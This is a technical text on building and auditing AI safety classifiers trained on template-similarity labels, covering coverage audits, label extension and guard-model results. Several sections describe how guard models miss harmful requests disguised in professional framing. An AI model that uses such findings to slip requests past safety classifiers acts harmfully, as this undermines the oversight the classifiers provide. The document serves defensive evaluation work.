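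According to Shin and colleagues, how well a model learns the hard pattern depends on the number of texts that contain both the easy and the hard pattern, regardless of the size of the whole labelled set. At a threshold of 0.80, the invented pool supplies at most ten such adversarial prompts, and adding thousands of plain requests wouldn't change that number. In a simulation with very few of these texts, the model did poorly on the hard pattern and could get worse at the easy one.

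Shin and colleagues also propose a way to find texts with both patterns. They treat the texts the labelling model is least confident about as examples of the hard pattern, then look for confidently labelled texts that resemble them. This would work poorly with similarity scores because nearly all low-scoring texts in a typical pool are safe. A developer would instead have to start from a few disguised prompts already known to be harmful.

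Novel texts may have no labelled neighbours at all, and the bound can still hold. In the invented pool, the 50 novel prompts make up 4.7% of the 1,070 harmful prompts without a label. With *q* at 0.05, the theorem doesn't require so small a group to have any labelled neighbours, so the 12% guarantee would hold even if the classifier missed all 50. The guarantee limits total errors to 127 but doesn't limit how many fall in one group.

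If a group larger than *q* has no labelled neighbours, *c* is zero for the whole class and the guarantee no longer holds, even for well-connected texts. The 240 unlabelled adversarial prompts, 22% of the total, could have this effect. A developer could keep the guarantee for plain and atypical prompts by splitting the class into groups and calculating a bound for each, because Lang and colleagues' results also hold for separate groups.

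The classifier may still work on inputs that got no label, though nothing guarantees it. A language model that read about identity theft during pretraining may recognise a request for help with it, even if no template or labelled text mentions identity theft. But this ability comes from pretraining, and the similarity labels do little to test or improve it.

### Relearning the labelling rule

A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly by reproducing the rule that produced them. In Lang and colleagues' film-review example, a classifier that takes word counts as input can put all its weight on the two keywords, "incredible" and "horrible". It then makes no errors on the training labels but has no basis for judging a review that contains neither word. Its prediction changes when a paraphrase drops the keyword, so it isn't robust and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

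In similarity labelling, relearning is easiest when the classifier uses the encoder that produced the labels. With a single harmful template *h* and a threshold *τ*, the rule labels a text harmful if

$$z\cdot h \ge \tau$$

A linear classifier on the same embeddings predicts "harmful" if *w* · *z* + *b* is at least 0. Setting *w* = *h* and *b* = −*τ* makes it identical to the labelling rule. This also works when *h* is a prototype or a difference between two class averages. If the rule uses the highest similarity to any of several templates, a small neural network can reproduce it by computing the similarities and taking the largest.

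If the developer labelled the remaining texts safe, a classifier that relearns the rule misses every harmful text below the threshold. The result is less damaging if the developer used templates for both classes and left out the middle band. The classifier may then learn whether a text is closer to the harmful or the safe templates and classify the middle band the same way. But the difference score already makes that comparison without training.

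The film-review classifier couldn't fully relearn the keyword rule because an embedding doesn't record exactly which words a text contains. It disagreed with 12% of the labels on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones, and most of the disagreements on negative reviews were corrections. A classifier that uses the same encoder as the labelling rule doesn't have this obstacle to relearning the rule.

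Larger models can have the same problem. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* recounts a 2023 observation by Burns et al. that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes learns to mimic the weaker model, including its limitations. Fine-tuning a language model on the raw text makes relearning the template-similarity rule harder but doesn't rule it out.

To test whether the trained classifier has only relearned the similarity rule, a developer can hand-label a set of harmful and safe texts that all score below the threshold, then compare the ROC-AUC of the classifier and the similarity score on them. If the classifier does no better, it has added nothing where the rule gave no labels. Doing better than similarity may be possible, since Kadadekar's linear classifiers did much better than prototype similarity on the same embeddings, although they learned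 from true labels.

### Deleting what triggered the label

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, studied relearning in a simpler kind of automatic labelling. A user supplies a few seed words for each class, such as "happy" for positive texts, and a program labels every document that contains one. Between 11% and 32% of the labels were wrong on their six datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, a classifier trained on all the labels scored 80.1%, compared with 90.6% when the researchers used the true labels to remove the wrong ones.

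Developers usually try to find wrong labels by training a classifier and discarding the labels it is least confident about. This worked badly when seed words were used to assign the labels, because the classifier learned to be confident about any text that contained one. Dong and colleagues then replaced the wrong labels with the same number of random errors, distributed over the classes in the same way. The classifier's confidence then indicated which labels were correct, so the difficulty came from the systematic link between seed words and errors rather than the number of errors.

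Similarity labelling also makes systematic errors. If a template about car theft matches questions about video games, the wrong labels all go to similar texts, and a classifier can learn to predict those labels with confidence. Its confidence is then unreliable for finding wrong labels to correct or remove.

To remedy this, Dong and colleagues deleted the seed words from the labelled documents before training a classifier to judge the labels. They then trained a final classifier on the half of the labels that the first classifier was most confident about. On New York Times articles in 26 categories, this improved on ordinary confidence selection by up to about 40 points in micro-F1, which counts every document equally, and about 20 in macro-F1, which counts every category equally.

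They also tried deleting words at random, for cases where the seed words are unknown. This often worked even better. Suppose that a document contains *n*ₛ seed words and *n*꜀ other words that indicate its true class, and that each word has a probability *p* of deletion. The chance of removing every seed word while keeping at least one useful word is

$$p^{\,n_s}\left(1-p^{\,n_c}\right)$$

which is highest at

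$$p=\left(\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_c}\right)^{1/n_c}$$

For short news items with one seed word and about 27 useful words, deleting 88% of the words works best and succeeds 85% of the time. The best deletion rate is so high because one useful word is enough to count as a success.

The equivalent for embeddings is less obvious because no single word triggers the label. If ten words together brought a text above the threshold and 27 others indicated its class, the formula would give at most a 45% chance of success. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the triggering words and the useful words as separate, whereas in a plain request for help with a crime they are largely the same.

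A developer could adapt the idea in several ways, none of which Dong and colleagues tested:

- Train the classifier on a different representation, either by fine-tuning a language model on the raw text or by using another encoder. This is the simplest option. It only partly solves the problem, because general-purpose encoders tend to respond to topic in similar ways.
- Delete the passages responsible for the match. For a long text, a program can remove one sentence at a time, starting with the one whose removal lowers the similarity most, until the text falls below the threshold. The classifier then has to learn from what remains. If what remains is harmless, however, the label "harmful" has become wrong, and a prompt of one sentence has nothing left.
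- Remove the template's direction from the embedding by replacing *z* with *z* − (*z* · *h*)*h*. A linear classifier can no longer compute the similarity. The length of the new vector is √(1 − *s*²), where *s* is the similarity, so a more flexible classifier could still recover it unless the developer rescales every vector to length 1.

If 200 templates point in independent directions, removing those directions from a 384-dimensional embedding leaves only 184 dimensions, and the removed dimensions probably hold much of the embedding's information about harm. The method therefore suits a few prototypes better than a large template set.

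### How existing guard models do on new prompts

Tests of existing guard models on unfamiliar attacks give some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. Every guard model with published figures for both sets was less accurate on the new prompts.

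These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were safe but only ten of the new ones were. A guard that passes nearly everything therefore looks much better on the public set. For a fairer comparison, the last two columns of the table use Young's totals to give the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, out of 800 public and 135 new ones. They give ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten new safe prompts each guard classified correctly.

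| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
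| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different share of safe prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also shows no clear loss after the correction. But the three guards that did best on the public prompts caught far fewer of the new ones, and Qwen3Guard-8B lost between 53 and 62 points.

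Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which would inflate their scores on those prompts, but notes that this is unproven. The new prompts may also be harder. Young created them for the study and may have favoured styles of attack expected to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Annotators agreed closely on the new prompts' labels, but some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt presented as a hard-to-detect attack is a reasonable question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

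ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy also varied with the instructions that came with each prompt, from 48.6% to 69.3%. LlamaGuard-3-8B's low detection rate is hard to reconcile with the average F1 of 79.6 that Chrabąszcz and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 on other datasets. The differences between old and new prompts are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

Young's results show that a guard can perform very well on familiar kinds of prompt and poorly on harmful requests in professional language. They don't measure how much harm similarity labels do, because none of these guards is known to have trained on such labels. But a developer whose templates come from public datasets will probably see at least some drop in performance of this kind, because most of the labelled texts will resemble those datasets.

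### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a safety classifier on similarity labels and reported its errors by distance from the templates. For safety data, it is therefore unknown how far the gap in the labels carries over to the classifier.

A developer can run a basic version of the experiment on public test sets, which already have labels. The developer computes each test prompt's similarity to the templates, groups the prompts by score, and counts the trained classifier's errors in each group. The test should include safe prompts too, because a classifier that flags everything would make no errors on harmful prompts at any similarity score.

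Disguised requests are difficult for any classifier, so a high error rate far from the templates wouldn't by itself prove that the labelling caused it. The developer also needs a second classifier of the same type, trained on the same number of harmful and safe texts from a labelled dataset selected without reference to the templates. If both classifiers miss the same share of distant texts, those texts are hard to classify whichever dataset is used. If the classifier trained on similarity labels misses a larger share, the difference is an estimate of how much the labelling method increased the share missed.

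## Auditing a labelled set for what it lacks

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled data it didn't train on. With similarity labels, this test set has the same gap as the training set, because the same rule labelled both. At a threshold of 0.80, plain requests make up 90% of the correctly labelled harmful prompts in the invented pool, and about 90% of those in any random split. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of plain harmful prompts, 50% of atypical ones, 10% of adversarial ones and no novel ones. It would catch 93% of the correctly labelled harmful prompts but only 73% of all the harmful prompts in the pool.

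The test is even more misleading if the developer labelled the rest safe. A classifier that flagged all 2,000 harmful prompts and nothing else would appear to have a precision of 46.5%, because 1,070 of those prompts are labelled "safe", while one that reproduced the similarity rule would get a perfect score.

Human labels don't help an auditor estimate how many harmful texts were missed if they all come from the selected texts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that decides which items people review. Suppose two pools contain the same texts, with the same true labels above the threshold, but in one pool every text below the threshold is harmful. An auditor who reads only the texts above the threshold sees the same evidence in both pools, and so can't rule out that every text below it is harmful.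 In the invented pool, the number of missed prompts could be anywhere from 0 to 99,000.

### Sampling by similarity band

An audit therefore has to include the remainder:

1. Fix the templates, encoder, score and threshold.
2. Draw a random sample of the labelled texts and have people label them without seeing the automatic labels. This gives the precision. If the rule also assigns safe labels, sample those too, since some may hide harmful texts.
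3. Divide the remainder into bands by similarity, and have people label a random sample from each band.
4. Weight each harmful text they find by the inverse of its band's sampling rate, and add up the weights.

If band *b* contains *N*ᵦ texts, of which people read *n*ᵦ and find *k*ᵦ harmful, the estimated number of harmful texts in the pool is

$$\hat M = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{n_b}\,k_b$$

The table applies this to the invented pool, with samples that contain about the expected number of harmful prompts.

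| Similarity | Prompts | Read | Harmful prompts found | Weight of each | Estimated harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above (labelled) | 1,000 | 200 | 186 | 5 | 930 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 2,842 | 300 | 54 | 9.5 | 512 |
| Below 0.65 | 96,158 | 1,200 | 7 | 80.1 | 561 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,700 | 247 | – | 2,003 |

The estimated coverage is 930 out of 2,003, or 46%, close to the true 46.5%. More than half of the missed prompts are in the lower band, but without the weights, most would seem to be just below the threshold, where people found 54 of the 61. The missed prompts are only about 1% of the pool, so reporting them as a share of all prompts would make the gap look negligible.

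The total is much less certain than it appears in the table. Finding seven harmful prompts in a sample of 1,200 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 225 to 1,156 harmful prompts in the lower band. That range alone means coverage could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. The middle band adds less uncertainty, with a range of about 390 to 650.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) describes a bootstrap for samples drawn by band, which gives a range for the total by repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the estimate. The method is meant for a few large bands, and the range will be rough here because one band has only seven finds.

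Sampling by band can save a lot of labelling if the score separates the classes well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated an audit of a text classifier by sampling 60 texts from each of ten model-score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling. The gain is smaller in the invented pool, where the standard error of the number of missed prompts is about 220 with the two samples above and about 264 with a single random sample of 1,500 from the whole remainder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the lower band, where similarity is a weak indicator of which prompts are harmful.

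Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that labels used to improve a rule can't also be used to measure it. If the developer reads the seven prompts and writes templates to match them, the new rule will cover those seven, but that is little evidence that it covers the hundreds nobody read. Auditing the new rule takes a fresh sample, but one sample can be used for several thresholds if the developer chooses them beforehand. From the lower-band sample above, the developer can already estimate that a threshold of 0.65 would miss about 561 harmful prompts.

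### When a sample finds nothing

The lower band contains 48 of the pool's 50 novel prompts. The chance that a random 1,200 of its 96,158 prompts include none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1{,}200}{96{,}158}\right)^{48} \approx 0.55$$

The sample from this band therefore probably contains no novel prompts. The other two are in the middle band, and even with that band's sample included, the audit has about a 44% chance of finding no novel harm. Reading about 5,800 prompts from the lower band would give a 95% chance of finding at least one novel prompt there.

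Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a cleverer choice of prompts could reduce this number only so far. Suppose an auditor wants to be able to rule out *m* or more missed items among *N*₀ excluded ones. Let *δ* be the risk of ruling them out wrongly and *β* the risk of failing to rule them out when there are none. If the auditor makes no assumptions about where the missed items are, the average number of labels needed when there are none is at least

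$$(1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

For 48 novel prompts in the lower band, with both risks at 5%, this is about 1,800.

A Swedish study of police reports is an example of an audit where positives are very rare. Police officers mark reports that seem to involve a hate crime, and experts check the marked ones. In 2022, the experts confirmed 2,695 hate crimes. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, trained a classifier on earlier reports and used it to estimate how many hate crimes the officers had missed among about 1.46 million reports.

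The classifier had an F1 of 0.96 on the reports that officers had marked. When Waldetoft and colleagues also sampled the unmarked reports, they estimated an F1 of 0.80 for all reports. The difference came from false alarms, since only about half of the 4,964 unmarked reports that the classifier flagged were hate crimes. They found no hate crimes in 200 draws from the 1,458,798 reports that were neither marked nor flagged, so their estimate of 0.80 includes no missed hate crimes from that group.

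They then estimated the total in three ways, each with 200 labels:

| Method | Estimated hate crimes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw reports in proportion to the classifier's score | 6,051 | 548 |
| Draw 100 flagged and 100 unflagged reports at random | 4,618 | 263 |
| The same, using the scores to adjust the unflagged part | 6,193 | 1,220 |

The second method has the smallest standard error but the least credible result. None of the 100 sampled reports that the classifier had not flagged was a hate crime, so the unflagged group added nothing to the estimate or its error. But finding none in 100 draws from a group this large is compatible with as many as 43,000 hate crimes, at 95% confidence. A developer who finds nothing in the lower band should therefore report an upper limit, not zero. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, finding no missed items in a sample of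 300 from 70,000 excluded items is compatible with as many as 853 missed items, at 97.5% confidence.

With the first method, the 95% range for the total was 4,955 to 7,147. The officers had therefore missed between 2,260 and 4,452 hate crimes, and their marks covered about 45% of the total. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports for the same precision. However, the method rarely draws a hate crime with a very low score, and gives it a very large weight when it does. In simulations by Waldetoft and colleagues, such draws occasionally made the estimate far too high.

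Pinterest has used a similar method every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight of

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$$

*C* is the number of views and *s* is a risk score from a separate model. The small constant *ε* gives items with very low scores some chance of selection. A developer auditing a training pool, where every text counts equally, can set *ν* to 0.

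In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In simulations, raising the exponent *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% range by 46%, but at 4 the range was almost three times as wide as at 1. A poor risk score doesn't bias the estimate, because each item's weight corrects for its chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the range widened by 63%.

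### Withholding a family of templates

Since a sample of the remainder may contain no novel texts, a developer can make a known kind of harm novel to the classifier. The developer removes every template for that harm, such as identity theft, repeats the labelling and training, and tests the new classifier on hand-labelled prompts about identity theft. These should include harmless prompts, and the developer should run the same test on the original classifier for comparison. Repeating this for each kind of harm gives a range of results.

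The developer has to remove every identity-theft template, because any that remained would label most of the same texts. The developer also has to treat texts that match no template as the original procedure did. If that procedure labelled them safe, many identity-theft prompts will now enter training with the label "safe", as prompts about a truly new harm would.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a similar test on classifiers for malicious prompts, withholding whole datasets instead of kinds of harm. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless texts. A linear classifier using the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was withheld from training. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

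The losses varied widely around the average. On six datasets with an official test set, withholding the dataset from training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. This was partly because several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source of a prompt. A classifier trained to name the source was right 96.6% of the time. However, the losses remained large on datasets with both classes. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none eliminated the losses.

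A developer whose templates come from several public datasets can withhold them by source as well as by kind of harm. Both tests probably overestimate how well the templates cover new cases, because the developer already knew about the withheld family and it may share vocabulary with the families that remain.

### Clusters and outside writers

Clustering can reveal kinds of harm that the developer didn't think of. A program groups the remainder's embeddings, and the developer picks the clusters where few texts are close to any template. Someone then reads a few random texts from each of those clusters.

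Whether clustering beats a random sample depends on how the novel texts are distributed. Suppose a program divides the 99,000 unlabelled prompts into 200 clusters of equal size and someone reads ten prompts from each. If the 48 novel prompts are all in one cluster of 495, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%, almost the same as with a random sample of 2,000. But if the clusters vary in size and the novel prompts are all in one of only 100, ten prompts from it will almost certainly include one. Clustering is most useful when it puts unusual texts in small groups and reviewers read as many prompts from each small group as from each large one. A reader who finds one novel prompt can also check its neighbours.

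The audit of *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, used the same principle. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers, including at least two for each of the 41 reasons for exclusion. Weighting the results by the number of excluded papers under each reason gave an estimate that 4.5% of exclusions were wrong, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 8.4%. An auditor can weight texts drawn at random from clusters in the same way, but not texts chosen because they are near a cluster's centre or look suspicious, since their chance of selection is unknown.

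Clusters built with the encoder used for labelling repeat its mistakes. If that encoder places a disguised harmful request near harmless stories, the request will end up in their cluster. A second encoder may separate the request from the stories.

People who haven't seen the templates can also write test prompts. The developer gives them the content policy and asks for harmful requests and harmless prompts on the same subjects, in their own words. Such a test can reveal a lot, since even the best guard models missed most of Young's newly written prompts. The results describe the classifier's performance on those prompts only, and can't be added to the estimate of coverage because the prompts don't come from the pool.

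### Reporting recall by group and by band

The developer can also test the classifier on the audited prompts, provided that neither the prompts nor their near-copies are used in training. Suppose the classifier gives these results on the 247 harmful prompts in the audit table.

| Similarity | Harmful prompts found | Caught by the classifier | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | 186 | 180 | 97% |
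| 0.65 to 0.80 | 54 | 32 | 59% |
| Below 0.65 | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Counting every prompt equally gives a recall of 87%. Weighting each prompt by the inverse of its sampling rate gives 68%, which is the better estimate for the pool. The lower-band figure is very uncertain, since two out of seven has a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 71%. Finding 50 harmful prompts in that band would require reading about 8,600 prompts.

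Recall by group is even harder to estimate from the audit alone. The three samples would contain about nine adversarial prompts, two or three of them from the lower band. One more or one fewer from that band would change the estimated number of adversarial prompts in the pool by 80. For groups with so few sampled prompts, a developer also needs test prompts from outside writers or public datasets, and should report those results separately from the weighted estimates.

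### Annotator errors and gaps in the pool

All these calculations assume that people label the audited texts correctly, but some texts have no clear label. When *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 50 add-ons for AI agents that a security classifier was unsure about, experts disagreed about nine of them. Borderline prompts near the similarity threshold are likely to cause similar disagreements.

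Even rare mistakes matter when harm is rare. If annotators recognise a share *r* of harmful texts and wrongly flag a share *f* of safe ones, then a true rate *θ* will appear as

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues apply when false positives become too common:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

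In the lower band, 0.58% of the prompts are harmful. If annotators recognise 80% of these and wrongly flag 0.5% of the safe ones, the estimate is about 924 harmful prompts instead of 558. Having a second person check every flagged prompt in this band removes most of the false positives and takes little work, since only about a dozen prompts would be flagged.

Missed harm is harder to correct because rechecking the flagged prompts doesn't reveal it. If annotators overlook half of the 200 adversarial prompts in the lower band, the estimate falls by about 100, and the classifier's measured recall on adversarial prompts may be too high. A single value of *r* doesn't correct this if annotators recognise plain requests far more often than disguised ones. A developer can estimate *r* for disguised requests by mixing some known ones into the annotators' queue without telling them which.

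A sample drawn from a pool cannot show what the pool lacks. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* audited its screening and put recall at 98.6%, but only among the papers its searches had returned. The searches were in English, and the figure does not account for papers they missed. Similarly, a pool of prompts collected from English-speaking users last spring contains no requests in Tamil and no disguises invented since. Coverage measured on that pool would be the same whether or not the classifier could recognise such prompts.

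## Labelling more of the existing pool

More than half of the harmful prompts in the invented pool are in the remainder. The developer already has these texts, and labelling them can improve the classifier considerably. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small language model separately on two sources of labelled text. Trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, it detected 37% of the toxic queries that users had sent to a chatbot and 5% of the jailbreaks. Trained on about 5,000 queries to that chatbot, only about 90 of which were jailbreaks, it detected 69% and 84%. These results may overstate the benefit, since all the queries date from two weeks in spring 2023 and many of the jailbreaks may have shared their wording.

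### Extending labels to neighbouring texts

The cheapest source of new labels is the labelled set itself. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Train and You'll Miss It*, describe a method called Epoxy, which lets each labelling rule pass its labels to nearby texts. Rule *j* has its own radius *r*ⱼ, and the method works as follows:

1. Embed the pool and apply the rules.
2. Where rule *j* has labelled a text, keep the label.
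3. Where rule *j* has abstained, look for texts it did label within distance *r*ⱼ.
4. If there are any, copy the label of the nearest one. Otherwise the rule still abstains.
5. Combine the extended rules in the usual way.

The table of invented texts near the start shows both the benefit and the danger. With the harmful template alone, texts A and B got a harmful label, and text E, the story about the old thief, got none. E has a similarity of 0.99 to B, a cosine distance of 0.01, so a radius of 0.05 gives E the correct label. The question about a car battery has a similarity of 0.92 to B, a distance of 0.08, so it stays unlabelled at a radius of 0.05 but is wrongly labelled harmful at 0.10.

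Extension differs from lowering the threshold because it labels a text only if an already labelled text lies close enough. With a threshold of 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a radius of 0.10 (a similarity of 0.90, or about 26 degrees), extension can label a text up to 63 degrees from the template, where the similarity to the template is only 0.46. Lowering the threshold to 0.46 would label every text in that range.

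As in the expansion theory, the result depends on labelled neighbours, so the method reaches atypical texts sooner than isolated ones. A slightly reworded request probably has labelled neighbours, but a disguise that nobody else in the pool used does not. Repeating the extension would reach more distant texts, but each round would also copy the errors of the previous one.

#### Smoothness

Extension works only if neighbours usually belong to the same class, a property called smoothness. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, give a guarantee that depends on it. Let *M*(*r*) be the share of a rule's labelled texts that have a text of the other class within distance *r*, among those the rule left unlabelled. Let *a* be the rule's accuracy on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and *β* its accuracy on labelled texts close to the region it extends into.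 The accuracy of the new labels is then at least

$$a-(1+\beta)\,M(r)$$

Since *β* is at most 1, the precision of the new labels is at least the old precision minus *M*(*r*). If a rule is 93% precise and 5% of its labelled texts have a neighbour of the other class, at least 88% of the new labels are correct. If 30% do, the lower bound falls to 63%. *M*(*r*) counts each labelled text once, however many neighbours it has, so one car-theft prompt surrounded by hundreds of questions about video games could produce more wrong labels than the formula accounts for.

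A developer can estimate smoothness from hand-labelled texts by counting how often two texts within a given distance have different labels. The count should include only pairs with at least one harmful text, because in a pool that is 98% safe, nearly all random pairs share a label and any encoder looks smooth.

#### Reported gains

Chen and colleagues tested Epoxy on three text tasks and three video tasks. The table shows scores for the text tasks before and after extension. Scores are accuracy, except in the last row, which shows F1.

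| Task | Average coverage of a rule | Rules combined, no classifier | Classifier trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments on YouTube | 16.2% → 22.9% | 83.6 → 89.6 | 90.0 → 94.1 |
| Mood of tweets about weather | 8.8% → 9.0% | 78.0 → 82.0 | 85.6 → 86.8 |
| Married couples in news articles | 3.8% → 7.7% | 47.0 → 48.4 | 49.6 → 51.3 |

The last column matters most for a safety classifier, and its gains are smaller on two of the three tasks. A trained classifier generalises beyond its labels, so extension helps it less. On the video tasks, the classifier gained less than one point in five of six comparisons and 12 points in the other. Using a single radius for all the rules lowered performance by 3.0 points on average, compared with separate radii. Performance rose as the radii grew from zero and fell once they became too large.

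Liger, the 2022 successor, extends labels in the same way but also divides the embedding space into parts and estimates each rule's accuracy separately in each. With newer embeddings, it scored 14.1 points higher on average than the unextended rules. Half of that average comes from one task, recognising basketball videos, where the score rose from 27.9 to 69.6. Extension alone added 13.1 points on average and partitioning alone 3.8. (These figures follow from the paper's table of results. Its text swaps them.)

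One of the Liger experiments suggests a simple way to make an encoder smoother. In the task of identifying married couples, the same sentence can mention several pairs of people, so examples with identical embeddings had different labels. Chen and colleagues appended the question "Are [person 1] and [person 2] spouses?" to each sentence before embedding it, and F1 rose from 48.5 to 52.2. A developer could try adding a question about the writer's intent to each prompt, though nobody appears to have tested this on safety data.

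These gains probably overstate what extension would add to similarity labelling. Many of the rules in the text experiments looked for phrases such as "check out", so the embeddings added information that the rules lacked. A similarity rule already uses an embedding, so extending it with a different encoder would probably add more than reusing the same one.

Google has used spread labels more cautiously, to help choose what people label rather than as training data. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for ads that become offensive only beside a particular search query, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" beside a search for a child's graduation dress. Google links ads with similar images or landing pages in a graph and spreads the "offensive" label from ads that people have labelled. It uses the ads that score above a threshold to find borderline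 pairs of query and ad. People label several thousand of these pairs, and Google trains a large "teacher" model on them. The teacher then labels millions more for the small model that screens live traffic.

In a live test, the new system cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without raising the false-positive rate. The older system had a weaker model and no teacher, so the test doesn't show how much the graph contributed. Still, the design avoids the main danger of extension, because a wrong prediction from the graph wastes some of an annotator's time but does not become a wrong label.

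### Choosing texts for people to label

If people read part of the remainder, the developer has to decide which part. Suppose they can read 1,000 prompts from the invented pool. The table compares a random 1,000 from the whole remainder with a random 1,000 from the band just below the threshold (similarity between 0.65 and 0.80).

| Harmful prompts found | Whole remainder | Band from 0.65 to 0.80 |
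|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.6 | 106 |
| Atypical | 4.2 | 60 |
| Adversarial | 2.4 | 14 |
| Novel | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 11 | 180 |

The high-scoring band yields more of every group, so it is the better place to start. But most of the adversarial and novel prompts score below 0.65, and reading only the high-scoring band will miss them. The human labels would then have the same gap as the automatic ones.

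Selecting examples by a classifier's harm score instead of by similarity has the same weakness. To find chatbot replies that are unsafe only in context, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, labelled 100 replies and trained a classifier. They then sent replies with a comparatively high unsafe probability to annotators and used the results to improve the classifier. This saves a lot of reading, but annotators never see kinds of unsafe reply that the early classifier scores low, so later versions have no examples of them to learn from.

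#### Mixing selection rules

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose texts to label for its moderation classifier. OpenAI scored a large random sample of production traffic with the latest classifier, then selected texts in three ways in parallel. It chose some at random, some that scored above a threshold for a category of harm, and some that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. It also weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another supplied only about ten times as many texts.

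To test the mixture, they started two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples. Over three rounds, each classifier scored 500,000 production texts and got about 2,000 new labelled ones, chosen by the mixture for one classifier and at random for the other. About 40% of the texts chosen by the mixture were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the mixture's texts and 0.09% of the random ones, which would be 37 and about two examples in a batch of 2,000. A batch of that size would have 13 examples of threatening hate speech if chosen by the mixture and fewer than one if chosen at random.

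The classifier trained with the mixture improved more in all eight categories. The experiment didn't test the three selections separately, so the gain may come mostly from high-scoring texts. Of the three, only the random selection is sure to reach a harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

Labelling the texts a classifier is uncertain about helps correct its boundary, as the hand labels for mixed skies did in the cloud study. But these texts can be repetitive. If a thousand prompts use the same popular jailbreak and score near 0.5, they can fill a whole batch.

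Diverse selection avoids missing small clusters of texts by drawing from every cluster. Suppose three clusters contain 900, 90 and 10 texts, and the budget is 30 labels. A random sample would contain about 27, three and none from each, respectively. Taking one text from each cluster in turn gives ten from each.

*ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard models of that name, describes choosing texts to label by both uncertainty and diversity. The developers had about 134,000 texts, most written by language models. They embedded and clustered the texts, and had another model estimate the probability *p* that each one broke the policy. They kept the texts with the smallest |*p* − 0.5|, along with 10% of those on which the model was confident, in case it was wrong. They then drew from the clusters in turn to reduce these to 15,000, and three people labelled each text. The developers used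 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing.

On public tests, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 10.8% higher than the first Llama Guard, which had a similar amount of training data. The two differ in their base models and data sources, and the paper reports no version trained on randomly chosen texts, so how much the selection contributed is unknown. The 4,500 test texts were selected the same way, so results on them reflect performance on difficult texts better than performance on ordinary traffic.

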